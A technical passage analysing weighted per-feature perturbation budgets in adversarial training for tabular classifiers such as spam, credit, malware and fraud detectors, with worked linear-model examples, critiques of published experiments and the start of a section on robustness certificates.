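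A defender would more naturally set the accuracy the application requires and look for the most robust model that meets it. Suppose the spam detector needs a clean accuracy of at least 91%. The uniform budget at 0.7 meets this requirement and has a defense success rate of 89.6%, while the best weighted model that meets it, correlation at 0.5, reaches 87.3%. If 90.5% accuracy is enough, correlation at 0.7 has the highest success rate, 90.7%. On the credit data, the uniform budget at 0.5 and correlation weighting at 0.3 give practically the same result, with a success rate of 68.0% and a clean accuracy of about 66%. Shapley weighting at a distortion of 0.5 does somewhat better, with 69.7% and 66.5%.

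Correlation and Shapley weighting also keep a small advantage on EMBER. At a distortion of 11, they reach about the same defense success rate as the uniform budget at 18, and their clean accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher. The mask's advantage is much clearer. At a distortion of 25, it has a success rate of 95.8% with a clean accuracy of 95.7%, while no other method exceeds a 90.9% success rate at any distortion.

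It is unclear why correlation and Shapley weights give such similar results. They may simply assign similar radii on these datasets. For EMBER, anyone could check this by comparing the two score files in the published code. Or the weights may affect the training attack so little that quite different radii produce nearly the same model. Shuffling the Shapley values among the features and retraining would help distinguish these explanations. If the shuffled weights did as well as the real ones, the gain over the uniform budget would not come from knowing which features are important.

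## Should informative features get more room or less?

Correlation weighting gives the largest radii to the features that best predict the label, while a budget based on LowProFool's penalty would give them the smallest. For a linear model, we can work out the effect of each rule with simple algebra.

### Radii as penalties

Take a linear model with score wᵀx + b and labels y of −1 or 1. The margin y(wᵀx + b) is positive when the model is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·wᵀδ. In a box with radii r_i = ε/ω_i, the attacker moves every feature to its limit in the harmful direction, and the margin falls by

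Σ_i r_i|w_i|

For a general weighted budget ‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε with diagonal Ω, the worst-case margin is

y(wᵀx + b) − ε‖Ω⁻¹w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The value of q is 1 for the max norm, 2 for L2 and ∞ for L1. The amount subtracted is the same for every record. Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training with a penalty inside the loss, and each feature's radius sets the weight of the penalty on its coefficient.

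Giving a feature more room, meaning a larger perturbation radius, penalizes its coefficient more heavily, so the model relies on it less. This "protects" an important feature only in the sense that an attacker gains less by changing it.

### The lasso and the adaptive lasso

Statisticians know the penalty Σr_i|w_i| from the lasso, a form of linear regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and, as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, sets some of them to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the lasso is also the best defense against a particular attacker. Suppose a table A has one row per record and one column per feature, b holds the target values, and the attacker can add to column i any disturbance of L2 length up to c_i. For every choice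 of coefficients w,

max ‖b − (A + ΔA)w‖₂ = ‖b − Aw‖₂ + Σ_i c_i|w_i|

The left side can't exceed the right, by the triangle inequality. The attacker reaches the right side by aligning each column's perturbation with the model's existing errors, so each adds its full c_i|w_i|. Equal limits on columns of equal length give the ordinary lasso, and unequal limits give a weighted one.

These limits apply to whole columns, so the attacker may concentrate a feature's entire budget on a few records. Adversarial training limits the change to each record separately. If feature i can move by at most r_i in each of n records, its column can change by at most r_i√n, so the lasso penalty with c_i = r_i√n gives an upper bound on the damage. The bound is exact only when the model's errors are all the same size.

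When the features share one L2 budget, as in an ellipsoid, Xu and colleagues obtain an L2 penalty on the coefficients, which shrinks them but usually doesn't remove any. The elastic net, a standard regression method, uses both L1 and L2 penalties. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) interprets its two constants as the sizes of a feature-by-feature disturbance and a global one.

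The adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, penalizes strong features less. It first estimates the coefficients in the ordinary way, then penalizes each one in inverse proportion to its estimated size or a power of that size. Treated as perturbation budgets, these penalties give the strongest features the smallest radii, the opposite of correlation weighting.

The table compares the rules for three uncorrelated, standardized features whose correlations with the target are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With squared-error loss, each coefficient equals the correlation minus the penalty, or zero if the penalty is larger. The penalties add up to 0.3 in every row except the first.

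| Rule | Penalties | Coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Equal (lasso) | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.20, 0 |
| Proportional to correlation | 0.18, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.42, 0.21, 0.07 |
| Inverse (adaptive lasso) | 0.03, 0.07, 0.20 | 0.57, 0.23, 0 |

Penalties proportional to correlation shrink every coefficient by 30%. The model's scores get smaller, but it ranks the records in the same order as without a penalty.

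None of this shows that the adaptive lasso's weights are better against an attacker. Zou wanted accurate estimates from unaltered data, where a heavy penalty on a strong feature only adds error. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing each limit c_i so that the noise in feature i rarely exceeds c_i, and give a way to do this using only the noise's mean and variance. This choice does not depend on how well the feature predicts the target.

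### Two features, three attackers

The same calculation works for classification. Suppose two features are independent within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are ±1.0 for the strong feature and ±0.3 for the weak one, and the two classes are equally common. The attacker can shift each feature by up to its own radius, and the two radii add up to 1.0.

The worst attack moves each class mean toward the other class by the feature's radius. The best linear classifier gives each feature a coefficient proportional to its remaining mean, or zero if nothing remains. Its accuracy under attack is Φ(√(m_1² + m_2²)), where m_1 and m_2 are the remaining means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

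| Radii | Strong, weak | Remaining means | Best accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0 | 69% |
| Proportional to the means | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.07 | 60% |
| Reversed | 0.23, 0.77 | 0.77, 0 | 78% |

Each figure assumes a different attacker, so we can't conclude from them that the reversed rule is best. Its 78% comes from facing an attacker who can hardly change the strong feature. A fair comparison tests the trained models against the same attacker. There are only two distinct models, because equal and reversed radii both lead the classifier to ignore the weak feature.

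| Attacker's radii | Strong feature only | Both features, coefficients 1 : 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Equal | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| Proportional to the means | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| Reversed | 77.9% | 72.6% |

Against each attacker, the model trained on that attacker's own perturbation set does better. With exact training and enough data, no other set can give a lower worst-case loss against that attacker. A defender who knows what the attacker can change should therefore train on exactly those changes, however informative the features are. Rules that set budgets by feature importance matter when the attacker's set is unknown or the training is imperfect.

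Radii proportional to the means (right-hand column) produce the same model as ordinary training, because they reduce every mean by the same fraction and leave the ratios unchanged. Correlation weighting on standardized data does this, since its radii in the original units are proportional to the gap between the class means. For independent, normally distributed features and a box-shaped perturbation set, it therefore doesn't change the best linear classifier until the radii are large enough to reduce every mean to zero at once. With more skewed radii, such as 0.9 and 0.1, the remaining means are 0.1 and 0.2, and the classifier relies mainly on the weak feature.

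The results differ for an L2 budget with the same feature radii. The table gives the coefficients of the strong and weak features in the best classifier.

| Radii | Box | Ellipsoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1 : 0 | 1 : 0.30 |
| Proportional to the means | 1 : 0.30 | 1 : 0.92 |
| Reversed | 1 : 0 | 1 : 0.09 |

Here the uniform budget changes nothing, while proportional radii make the classifier use the two features almost equally and reduce its clean accuracy from 85.2% to 82.6%. Erdemir and colleagues use L2 budgets, so an exact version of their correlation weighting should shift a model toward weaker features. Their experiments may not show this shift, because the training attack given in their paper uses the weights only to shorten the perturbation.

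### When training misses the best model

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends part of this result beyond normal distributions. The extension assumes that the features are independent within each class and have opposite means in the two classes. If the attacker can move every feature by ε, the exact solution for a linear support vector machine gives a coefficient of zero to any feature whose mean is no larger than ε. The proof compares each feature with the budget separately, so it should also work when each feature has its own radius.

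Adversarial training may not find this solution, because it alternates between attacking the current model and updating it. Suppose the weak feature has a mean of 0.3 in the positive class and a radius of 0.5. If its coefficient is positive, the attack moves the mean to −0.2. A model trained to completion on the altered data then gives the feature a negative coefficient, so the next attack moves the mean to 0.8, and the coefficient turns positive again.

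In a simulation, Balcan and colleagues combined one feature that matched the label 70% of the time with 2,000 weak ones that the attack could reverse. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. Directly minimizing the loss with the formula for the worst attack substituted in gave 70% accuracy both with and without the attack. On handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the model took one gradient step between attacks. With three steps, alternating training lost almost 20 percentage points. PGD training normally takes a single step after each attack, so this problem should affect it less.

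The choice of weights affects how many features are at risk of having coefficients that flip back and forth. Under correlation weighting in a box, either every radius exceeds its feature's mean or none does. Reversed weights give the weakest features the largest radii, so those features' coefficients are the most likely to flip.

### The attacker's distance and the data's

A feature can be informative and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the label and robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation. To test whether useful but non-robust features exist, they altered CIFAR-10 photographs very slightly until an ordinary network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then labeled each photograph with that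 class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a human viewer. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% by guessing.

These small perturbations therefore changed patterns that predict the class. A budget large enough to stop a model from using such patterns lowers accuracy because it removes information about the class.

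Ilyas and colleagues explain the vulnerability with two normally distributed classes that have means ±μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier has coefficients Σ⁻¹μ and measures changes by the Mahalanobis distance, but an L2 budget allows the attacker steps of the same length in every direction, even those in which the data hardly vary. They show that, for a given total variance, the attack adds the least loss when the data vary equally in all directions, which makes the two distances the same except for scale.

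Adversarial training reduces this mismatch. The model learns the correct means but replaces the covariance matrix with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

where I is the identity matrix and λ generally falls as the attacker's budget grows. For two features with variances of 1 and 0.01 and λ = 10, the learned variances are about 1.19 and 0.14. The ratio between them falls from 100 to about 9, which makes the classifier far less sensitive to the narrow feature, even if that feature predicts the label well.

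A budget based on the covariance within each class removes the mismatch altogether. The worst attack then reduces the average margin by ε√(wᵀΣw), and √(wᵀΣw) is also the standard deviation of the score. Measured in standard deviations, the average margin becomes

wᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw) − ε

The attack reduces every linear classifier's margin by the same ε, so the classifier that was best without an attack is still best. For normally distributed data, training a linear model with this budget leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also adds no protection if the real attacker uses a different perturbation set.

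### Robust and non-robust blocks

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies which features to protect when some are more robust than others. The records are normally distributed, and a hidden linear rule with a little noise determines the labels. A linear classifier learns from n records with d features, and the theory describes what happens as n and d both grow. The budget is an ellipsoid, δᵀDδ ≤ ε², where the inverse of D is the "defense matrix". In the main examples, this matrix is diagonal and its entries are the squared relative radii. Their total is fixed, so giving one feature more room leaves less for the others.

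The features are grouped into blocks, and features in the same block have the same variance. The attacker can move every feature equally far, so features with a large variance are robust and those with a small variance are not. The total error under attack is the clean error plus the boundary error, which is the share of records the model classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary.

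With only one block, the budget and the data have the same shape, as in the case without a mismatch above, and adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are plentiful. For two blocks, with variances of 5 and 0.2, Tanner and colleagues compared defenses with squared radii in the ratios 2 : 1, 1 : 1 and 1 : 2. With plenty of data, protecting the non-robust block more raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, so the total error could rise or fall.

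The reason is visible in the formula for the trained coefficients. With plentiful data, training multiplies each coefficient of the hidden rule by a number proportional to

v/(λ + Av + Bs)

where v is the feature's variance, s its entry in the defense matrix, λ the strength of ordinary regularization, and A and B positive constants that depend on the loss and the budget. If A and B are both 1 and λ is negligible, a uniform defense multiplies the robust coefficients by 0.83 and the non-robust ones by 0.17, a ratio of 5 to 1. With the same constants, extra protection for the non-robust block raises the ratio to 6.8, and extra protection for the robust block lowers it to 3.4. A uniform defense therefore already discourages the model from using non-robust features, which is why Tanner and colleagues consider it effective.

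They also state a theorem about shifting protection toward the robust block. As printed, the shift raises the clean error, lowers the boundary error, and always reduces the total if the test attack is weak enough. This can't be right for a fixed training budget, because the boundary error vanishes as the test attack shrinks, while the increase in clean error remains. The formulas in the proof suggest that the two signs are swapped, so the shift lowers the clean error and raises the boundary error, which does reduce the total against a weak attack. With this correction, the theorem no longer supports extra protection for non-robust features when attacks are weak.

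The simulation also can't separate the effect of giving non-robust features more room from the effect of giving less informative features more room. Its caption describes the two blocks as equally useful, but the listed settings give the hidden rule the same typical coefficients in both. If the blocks are equal in size, the robust block then accounts for about 96% of the variance in the hidden rule's score, which makes the non-robust block the less informative one.

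Another of their experiments addresses informativeness more directly. When the attack acts mainly along directions that have no bearing on the label, a large enough training budget eliminates the boundary error without raising the clean error, because the model stops using those directions. When the attack acts along the direction that determines the label, a larger training budget helps only up to a point, so the defender has to tune it. Too much room is therefore harmful only for informative features.

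### Uniform, proportional and inverse defenses

Tanner and colleagues tested these ideas on two image tasks: distinguishing two of the CIFAR-10 classes, and distinguishing odd-numbered from even-numbered classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They replaced the pixels with principal components, uncorrelated combinations of pixels ordered by variance. They kept 2,500 components for CIFAR-10 and 500 for Fashion-MNIST, and chose the cutoff between robust and non-robust components by hand.

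For models trained without attacks, nearly all of the vulnerability came from the non-robust components. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 22.25% without an attack to 26.45% when the attack could change all components. It also reached 26.45% when the attack was limited to the non-robust components, but only 22.30% when it was limited to the robust ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rose from 3.96% to 6.35% under the full attack, to 5.95% under the attack on non-robust components, and to 4.27% under the attack on robust ones.

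They then trained with three defense matrices, whose entries were equal, proportional to each component's variance, or inversely proportional to it. The proportional matrix depends on variance, not on correlation with the label. It is the Mahalanobis budget because principal components are uncorrelated.

| Training | Clean error, CIFAR-10 | Clean error, Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 22.25% | 3.96% |
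| Uniform | 19.50% | 3.95% |
| Proportional to variance | 22.10% | 3.91% |
| Inverse to variance | 19.65% | 3.92% |

Tanner and colleagues conclude that the uniform and inverse defenses protect better than the proportional one. The clean errors on CIFAR-10 fit the theory, since the error with the proportional defense was almost the same as without adversarial training. The other two defenses penalize low-variance components more heavily, which also seems to have reduced overfitting on this dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the clean errors barely differ.

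This is a small trial with linear models, and the paper reports no variation between runs. The test attack also appears to treat all components alike, which matches the uniform defense. Erdemir and colleagues' covariance budgets usually beat the uniform one, but most of their test attacks don't perturb all features equally, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

### Back to the pixels

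The linear penalty explains why two image methods with opposite rules both raised clean accuracy. PART lowers the budget on unimportant pixels, while SIP-AT freezes important ones. Both changes reduce the total penalty, by at most an eighth in PART and by about half or more with SIP-AT's gradient maps. SIP-AT's larger reduction fits its larger gains in clean accuracy and its losses under strong attacks.

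The theory doesn't explain why PART also slightly improved accuracy under full-strength attacks. With exact training and unlimited data, training on a smaller set of perturbations can't give a lower worst-case loss over the full set than training on the full set. Any real gain must come from differences between practice and theory, such as weak training attacks, overfitting, or a loss that tracks errors imperfectly. The linear model also has one fixed coefficient per pixel, whereas both image methods use a new map for every picture and the networks apply the same filters across the whole image. A penalty on one pixel in one photograph therefore has no simple equivalent in the linear calculation.

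The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the old label is still correct. Tanner and colleagues examine this with a second error measure, which ignores perturbations that change the label under the hidden rule. With plenty of data, its lowest value was below that of the usual error under attack. This is because the trained boundary is then close to the true one, so a perturbation that crosses the trained boundary often crosses the true one too, and the model is right to change its answer. In the simulation, the hidden rule determines where the label changes, but with photographs a person has to judge whether it has changed.

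## Do weighted budgets hold against other attacks?

On the spam data, Erdemir and colleagues' covariance budget had a higher defense success rate than the uniform budget against every uniform attack they tried, sometimes by 40 percentage points. Uniform attacks treat all features alike. With exact training, the uniform budget should have done at least as well against them, because the best defense against an attacker is to train on that attacker's own perturbation set. The covariance budget also did better than the uniform one against a set of altered PDF files. All these tests use the covariance of the benign class, so they don't show how correlation and Shapley weights would do.

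### Altered PDF files

The PDF dataset has 110,841 samples with 135 features each. The attack is EvadeML, which Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans published in 2016. It adds, removes and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF. Most attacks on real files only add content, because removing it could break the malware, so Erdemir and colleagues consider EvadeML stronger than most.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Defense success rate |
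| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.5% | 11.1% |
| Uniform budget | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| Covariance budget | 97.8% | 92.9% |

The covariance budget lets through 7.1% of attacked files, compared with 12.6% for the uniform budget, and has slightly higher clean accuracy. But most of the protection comes from adversarial training itself, since the uniform budget provides 76 of the 82 points gained over standard training.

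Erdemir and colleagues trained both adversarial models with an average ‖δ‖₂ of 1, where they saw each method perform best. If they judged this by the EvadeML results, they chose the budget partly on the test data. They took the attacked samples from a public repository instead of running EvadeML against their own models, so the 92.9% measures how well the model handles files built to fool a different detector.

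### Uniform attacks on the spam detector

For the spam detector, Erdemir and colleagues generated attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at two strengths, and DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA with the library's default settings. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input. JSMA changes a few features at a time, choosing those that most influence the output. Each cell gives the percentage for the uniform budget, then for the covariance budget.

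| Average ‖δ‖₂ in training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.5 | FGSM, ε = 1 | Carlini-Wagner | JSMA | DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.6 / 91.9 | 24.1 / 28.7 | 20.2 / 27.1 | 38.9 / 49.6 | 41.5 / 49.6 | 39.3 / 51.7 |
| 0.3 | 90.4 / 91.3 | 25.2 / 32.2 | 21.6 / 30.9 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 46.4 / 52.7 | 47.4 / 54.6 |
| 0.5 | 87.1 / 87.8 | 27.1 / 43.9 | 23.1 / 36.1 | 50.1 / 55.2 | 49.5 / 53.7 | 49.8 / 64.3 |
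| 1 | 86.5 / 87.6 | 40.2 / 81.3 | 33.0 / 79.9 | 52.8 / 61.9 | 52.9 / 72.9 | 53.2 / 88.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.0 / 87.0 | 74.4 / 94.5 | 62.4 / 91.0 | 59.7 / 73.0 | 69.0 / 86.4 | 64.5 / 98.4 |

The covariance models also have higher clean accuracy in every row, so their gains don't seem to come from flagging more accounts. However, these can't be the same models as in the main spam tests, because the uniform model's clean accuracy at an average length of 1 was 90.5% there and is 86.5% here. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

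The FGSM results are less surprising given how long the perturbations are. With 31 features, moving each by ε = 0.5 gives an L2 length of about 2.8, and ε = 1 gives about 5.6. Uniform training at an average length of 1 covers only much smaller perturbations, so the theory doesn't predict that it will do best against FGSM, even though the attack treats all features alike.

### Longer perturbations and the Combo control

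PGD with an L2 limit allows a cleaner comparison because uniform training uses the same attack. Erdemir and colleagues ran it at four strengths and included Combo, which applies the weighted projection and then the uniform one. Each cell gives the defense success rates for the uniform budget, Combo and the covariance budget, in that order.

| Average ‖δ‖₂ in training | PGD limit 0.1 | PGD limit 0.3 | PGD limit 0.5 | PGD limit 0.7 |
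| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90.6 / 91.6 / 92.8 | 83.9 / 86.3 / 88.2 | 16.6 / 24.4 / 35.0 | 14.8 / 19.2 / 21.4 |
| 0.3 | 92.6 / 93.0 / 93.2 | 89.1 / 89.2 / 91.0 | 30.5 / 47.9 / 61.8 | 20.9 / 31.5 / 46.3 |
| 0.5 | 92.9 / 93.1 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 91.4 / 91.5 | 88.0 / 89.3 / 89.5 | 86.5 / 87.2 / 87.7 |
| 1 | 93.2 / 94.4 / 94.5 | 91.9 / 92.4 / 94.2 | 90.2 / 91.4 / 93.3 | 88.4 / 91.3 / 93.1 |
| 1.5 | 93.2 / 94.3 / 94.5 | 92.0 / 93.1 / 94.4 | 90.6 / 92.3 / 93.8 | 89.8 / 91.8 / 93.5 |

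The covariance budget leads the uniform one by at most 4.8 points when the attack is no longer than the average training perturbation, and by up to 31 points when the attack is longer.

This pattern could come from matching the models on average perturbation length. In uniform training at 0.3, perturbations usually have exactly that length, while a weighted model's average of 0.3 might come from equal numbers of perturbations of lengths 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted model would then have trained on some longer perturbations, which should help against an attack of length 0.5.

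A small difference in length would be enough. Against that attack, the uniform model's success rate rises from 30.5% to 88.0% as the training length increases from 0.3 to 0.5. If the rise were linear, a uniform model trained at about 0.41 would match the covariance model's 61.8%.

Combo can be used to test this explanation because it strictly caps ‖δ‖₂. With training at 0.3 and an attack at 0.5, it keeps 56% of the covariance budget's gain. In the six cases where the attack is longer than the training length, it keeps between 42% and 67%. Longer perturbations therefore seem to account for part of the gain.

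The explanation for the rest depends on the cap, which the paper doesn't report separately. If Erdemir and colleagues capped Combo at 0.3, it trained on nothing longer than the uniform model did and still had a success rate 17 points higher, so the shape of the weighted set would have helped. But that is hard to reconcile with the printed update, in which the weights only shorten the perturbation. If they raised the cap until the average reached 0.3, some of Combo's perturbations were longer than 0.3, and length might explain the whole gain. A histogram of ‖δ‖₂ for each model would show which cap they used.

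### Attacks that fail too often

He and colleagues call Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool unbounded attacks because they set no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack should eventually fool almost any model, and a robust model only forces it to make larger changes. DeepFool succeeded every time in the LowProFool experiments on four credit datasets, but it failed on 88.8% of the spam accounts against the covariance model trained at a length of 1. That failure rate suggests a problem with the attack, however strong the model is.

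The default settings may have stopped the search too early. Or Erdemir and colleagues may have attacked one network and reused the altered accounts on the others, since they don't say whether they ran the attacks separately on each model. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary of the model it attacks, so a second model with a slightly different boundary may still classify many of the altered accounts correctly.

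The attack could also fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't point toward harmful perturbations that exist nearby. Masking could arise in the softmax layer at the end of these networks. If the score for "spam" is 20 higher than the score for "legitimate", the probability of spam is about 0.999999998. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 1, and the gradient that the attack computes from it can become zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a modest change to the account would fool the model.

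Some results fit this explanation. Doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 in FGSM only lowers the success rate of the covariance model trained at 1 from 81.3% to 79.9%. But the drop could also be small because FGSM takes a single step, which can overshoot the region where the model is wrong. The PGD results look less like masking, since success rates fall as the attack gets stronger. Masking would affect both kinds of model, so it could explain the gap only if it were worse in the covariance models.

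### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs an attacker who knows the weights. In the earlier example with correlation weights, the three feature radii were 6.40, 3.20 and 1.07. Moving only the third feature by 2 therefore falls outside the set of perturbations allowed in training, even though the exact training attack on that set produces perturbations of length almost 6. An attacker who knows this would try the features with small radii first. Uniform PGD can also find such a change, but only if the gradient leads to it. Chen and colleagues' attacker had this kind of knowledge on the Twitter data.

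The attacks also have to be strong. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) give a useful example in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They train with a budget of 0.3 but attack with a larger budget of 0.5. Their attack first runs a version of PGD that obeys the dataset's constraints, then a slower search that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. As a control, they also run an "attack" that changes nothing, to measure how many errors the model makes anyway. On a loan dataset, a neural network called STG classified 52.6% of the attacked records correctly with ordinary training and 81.5% with adversarial training.

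Finally, the comparison should match the maximum length of the training perturbations as well as the average. For a weighted L2 budget with diagonal weights, the maximum is ε divided by the smallest weight. For the covariance budget, it is ε times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of S (the variance in the direction where the data vary most). Two uniform models could be trained, one at the weighted model's average length and the other at its maximum. If the weighted model resists the same attacks better than both, with no more false alarms, longer perturbations can't be the reason.

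Running each attack at increasing strengths until the model fails would show whether the attack works. In the PGD tests above, the covariance model trained at 1 still caught 93.1% of spammers at the highest strength, so the strength at which it fails is unknown.

### Typos, botnets and malware files

Even a strong attack on the feature values may differ from what a real attacker does. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects against realistic ones. They also measured what makes an unrealistic example useful, though they didn't use weighted budgets.

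For text, the unrealistic training attack misspells words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the training attack is PGD and the realistic one is FENCE, which keeps related features, such as packet and byte counts, consistent. For malware, the training attack is also PGD, and the realistic one is AIMED, which alters actual Windows files and runs them to check that they still work. The table shows the accuracy on examples from the realistic attack.

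| Data | Standard training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

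Training on PGD examples protected the botnet detectors completely but gave the malware detector almost no protection, even when the number of examples rose from 1,500 to 6,000. Training on realistic examples did help the malware detector, but AIMED took 45 seconds to make each one, while PGD took 0.002 seconds per example.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the perturbations and to which features they change. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two perturbations that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the botnet data, the similarity between PGD and FENCE perturbations was 0.88 to 0.97, and on the Neris data both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the similarity between PGD and AIMED perturbations was only 0.39.

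They measured size by dividing the length of each perturbation by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants to imitate. The average was 0.02 for PGD on malware and 42.26 for AIMED. The same table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for another attack whose average is also 0.02. The two standard deviations are probably swapped, which would mean that a few extreme files raise AIMED's average.

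The malware test is therefore not a fair trial of feature-space training in general. Its PGD perturbations were tiny and were generated using a neural network, while the detector was a random forest. Erdemir and colleagues used larger perturbations on neural networks, and even their uniform budget helped considerably against altered Windows programs. The botnet result also calls for some caution, because on the Rbot data the detector ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic only about 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Catching every attacked flow means little if the detector also flags most normal traffic, and the paper doesn't report how often the hardened models flagged normal traffic.

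A per-feature budget can change the direction of the training perturbations and which features they affect, two of the three things that mattered here, but it can also set them wrongly. AIMED changed 266 of the detector's 24,222 features in every file, and many of its changes affected imported functions. A mask that freezes import features, like the one for EMBER, would leave a model unprepared for AIMED.

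### Loan applications that obey the rules

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence on financial data, testing several attacks on the same neural network. One attack ignores the rules of the data, and the researchers discard any invalid records afterward. Another repairs the record after every step. On the Lending Club loan data, for example, it recalculates the monthly installment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. A third also uses a mask to freeze features the attacker doesn't control, such as credit-bureau records. All the attacks take ten steps and can change each processed feature by at most 0.1.

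The table gives the number of valid records that changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterward | Repaired after every step | Repaired and masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Discarding invalid records makes the loan model look almost invulnerable, when in fact the first attack was just bad at producing valid applications.

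On the loan data, the mask hardly affected how often the attack fooled the model, but it stopped the attack from breaking the rules. Without the mask, 73.2% of the changed decisions came from valid records, which implies a total of about 2,829. With the mask, there were 2,832, all from valid records. This is why the mask increased the count of changed decisions from valid records, even though it only takes options away from the attacker. On the online payments, the mask reduced the total from about 198 to 4. Knowing what the attacker can change matters far more when the model relies mainly on features that the attacker can't change.

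Zeng and colleagues also tested adversarial training against the repaired and masked attack. They measured PR-AUC, which is 1 if the model ranks every bad case above every good one, and about 0.20 for random ranking on the loan data. Adversarial training raised PR-AUC under this attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments. On the loans, the adversarially trained model did about as well under attack as the undefended model did without one (0.308).

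The paper doesn't say whether the training attack also repaired and masked the records. If it did neither, the loan result resembles the botnet result, in that training against an unrealistic attack stopped a realistic one. If it did both, the result shows that a mask works when the real attacker obeys the same mask. A case for per-feature budgets would need to compare training with and without these steps.

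### Scores based on impossible records

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show how much the choice of attacks can distort a robustness score. They tested one network-intrusion detector, made of decision trees, on 1,000 records with four original features, and didn't try adversarial training. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the drop in accuracy with two measures of how often the attacks succeed. It gives successes less weight if the altered records are invalid or very far from the originals.

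Against attacks that respect the categories in the data, the detector scored 65 on average and 13 against the most effective attacks. Against the original versions of the attacks, which ignore the categories, it scored 83 and 73, but it wasn't really more robust to them. One of them, HopSkipJump, changed 81.8% of the decisions by putting values as high as 247,739 in columns that can only hold 0 or 1, and the scoring method discounted nearly all of these successes. The average of 65 also overstates the detector's robustness because it includes an attack that never fooled the detector, so the 13 is more useful to a defender.

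The uniform attacks on the spam detector raise the same problem. Of its 31 features, 14 are whole numbers, but Erdemir and colleagues treat all of them as continuous, so an altered account could have a fractional number of followers. An attack can also change the ratio of followers to accounts followed without changing either count. Rounding the counts and recalculating the ratio during the attack would show how much of the covariance budget's advantage remains against accounts a spammer could create.

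## What certificates with per-feature radii show

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one input and one region by proving that no perturbation in the region changes the model's decision. Impossible records, such as accounts with a fractional number of followers, are also less of a problem for certificates. Including them makes the proof cover more than it needs to, but it still holds for every real account in the region.

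Erdemir and colleagues adapt two kinds of certificate to weighted budgets. One uses linear programming to bound the network's output, and the other uses the network's most common prediction across noisy copies of the input.

### Bounding the network's output

To certify a spam account, one has to show that no allowed perturbation can push its spam score below its score for "legitimate". An exact answer is impractical for large networks, because every ReLU unit can be either on or off. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a faster method in 2018, which replaces each unit with a looser linear description:

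1. Find the range of inputs that each unit in the first layer can receive. If a unit has coefficients w and receives a on the unaltered record, the range is a ± ε‖Ω⁻¹w‖_q, the same expression as in the penalty for a linear model.
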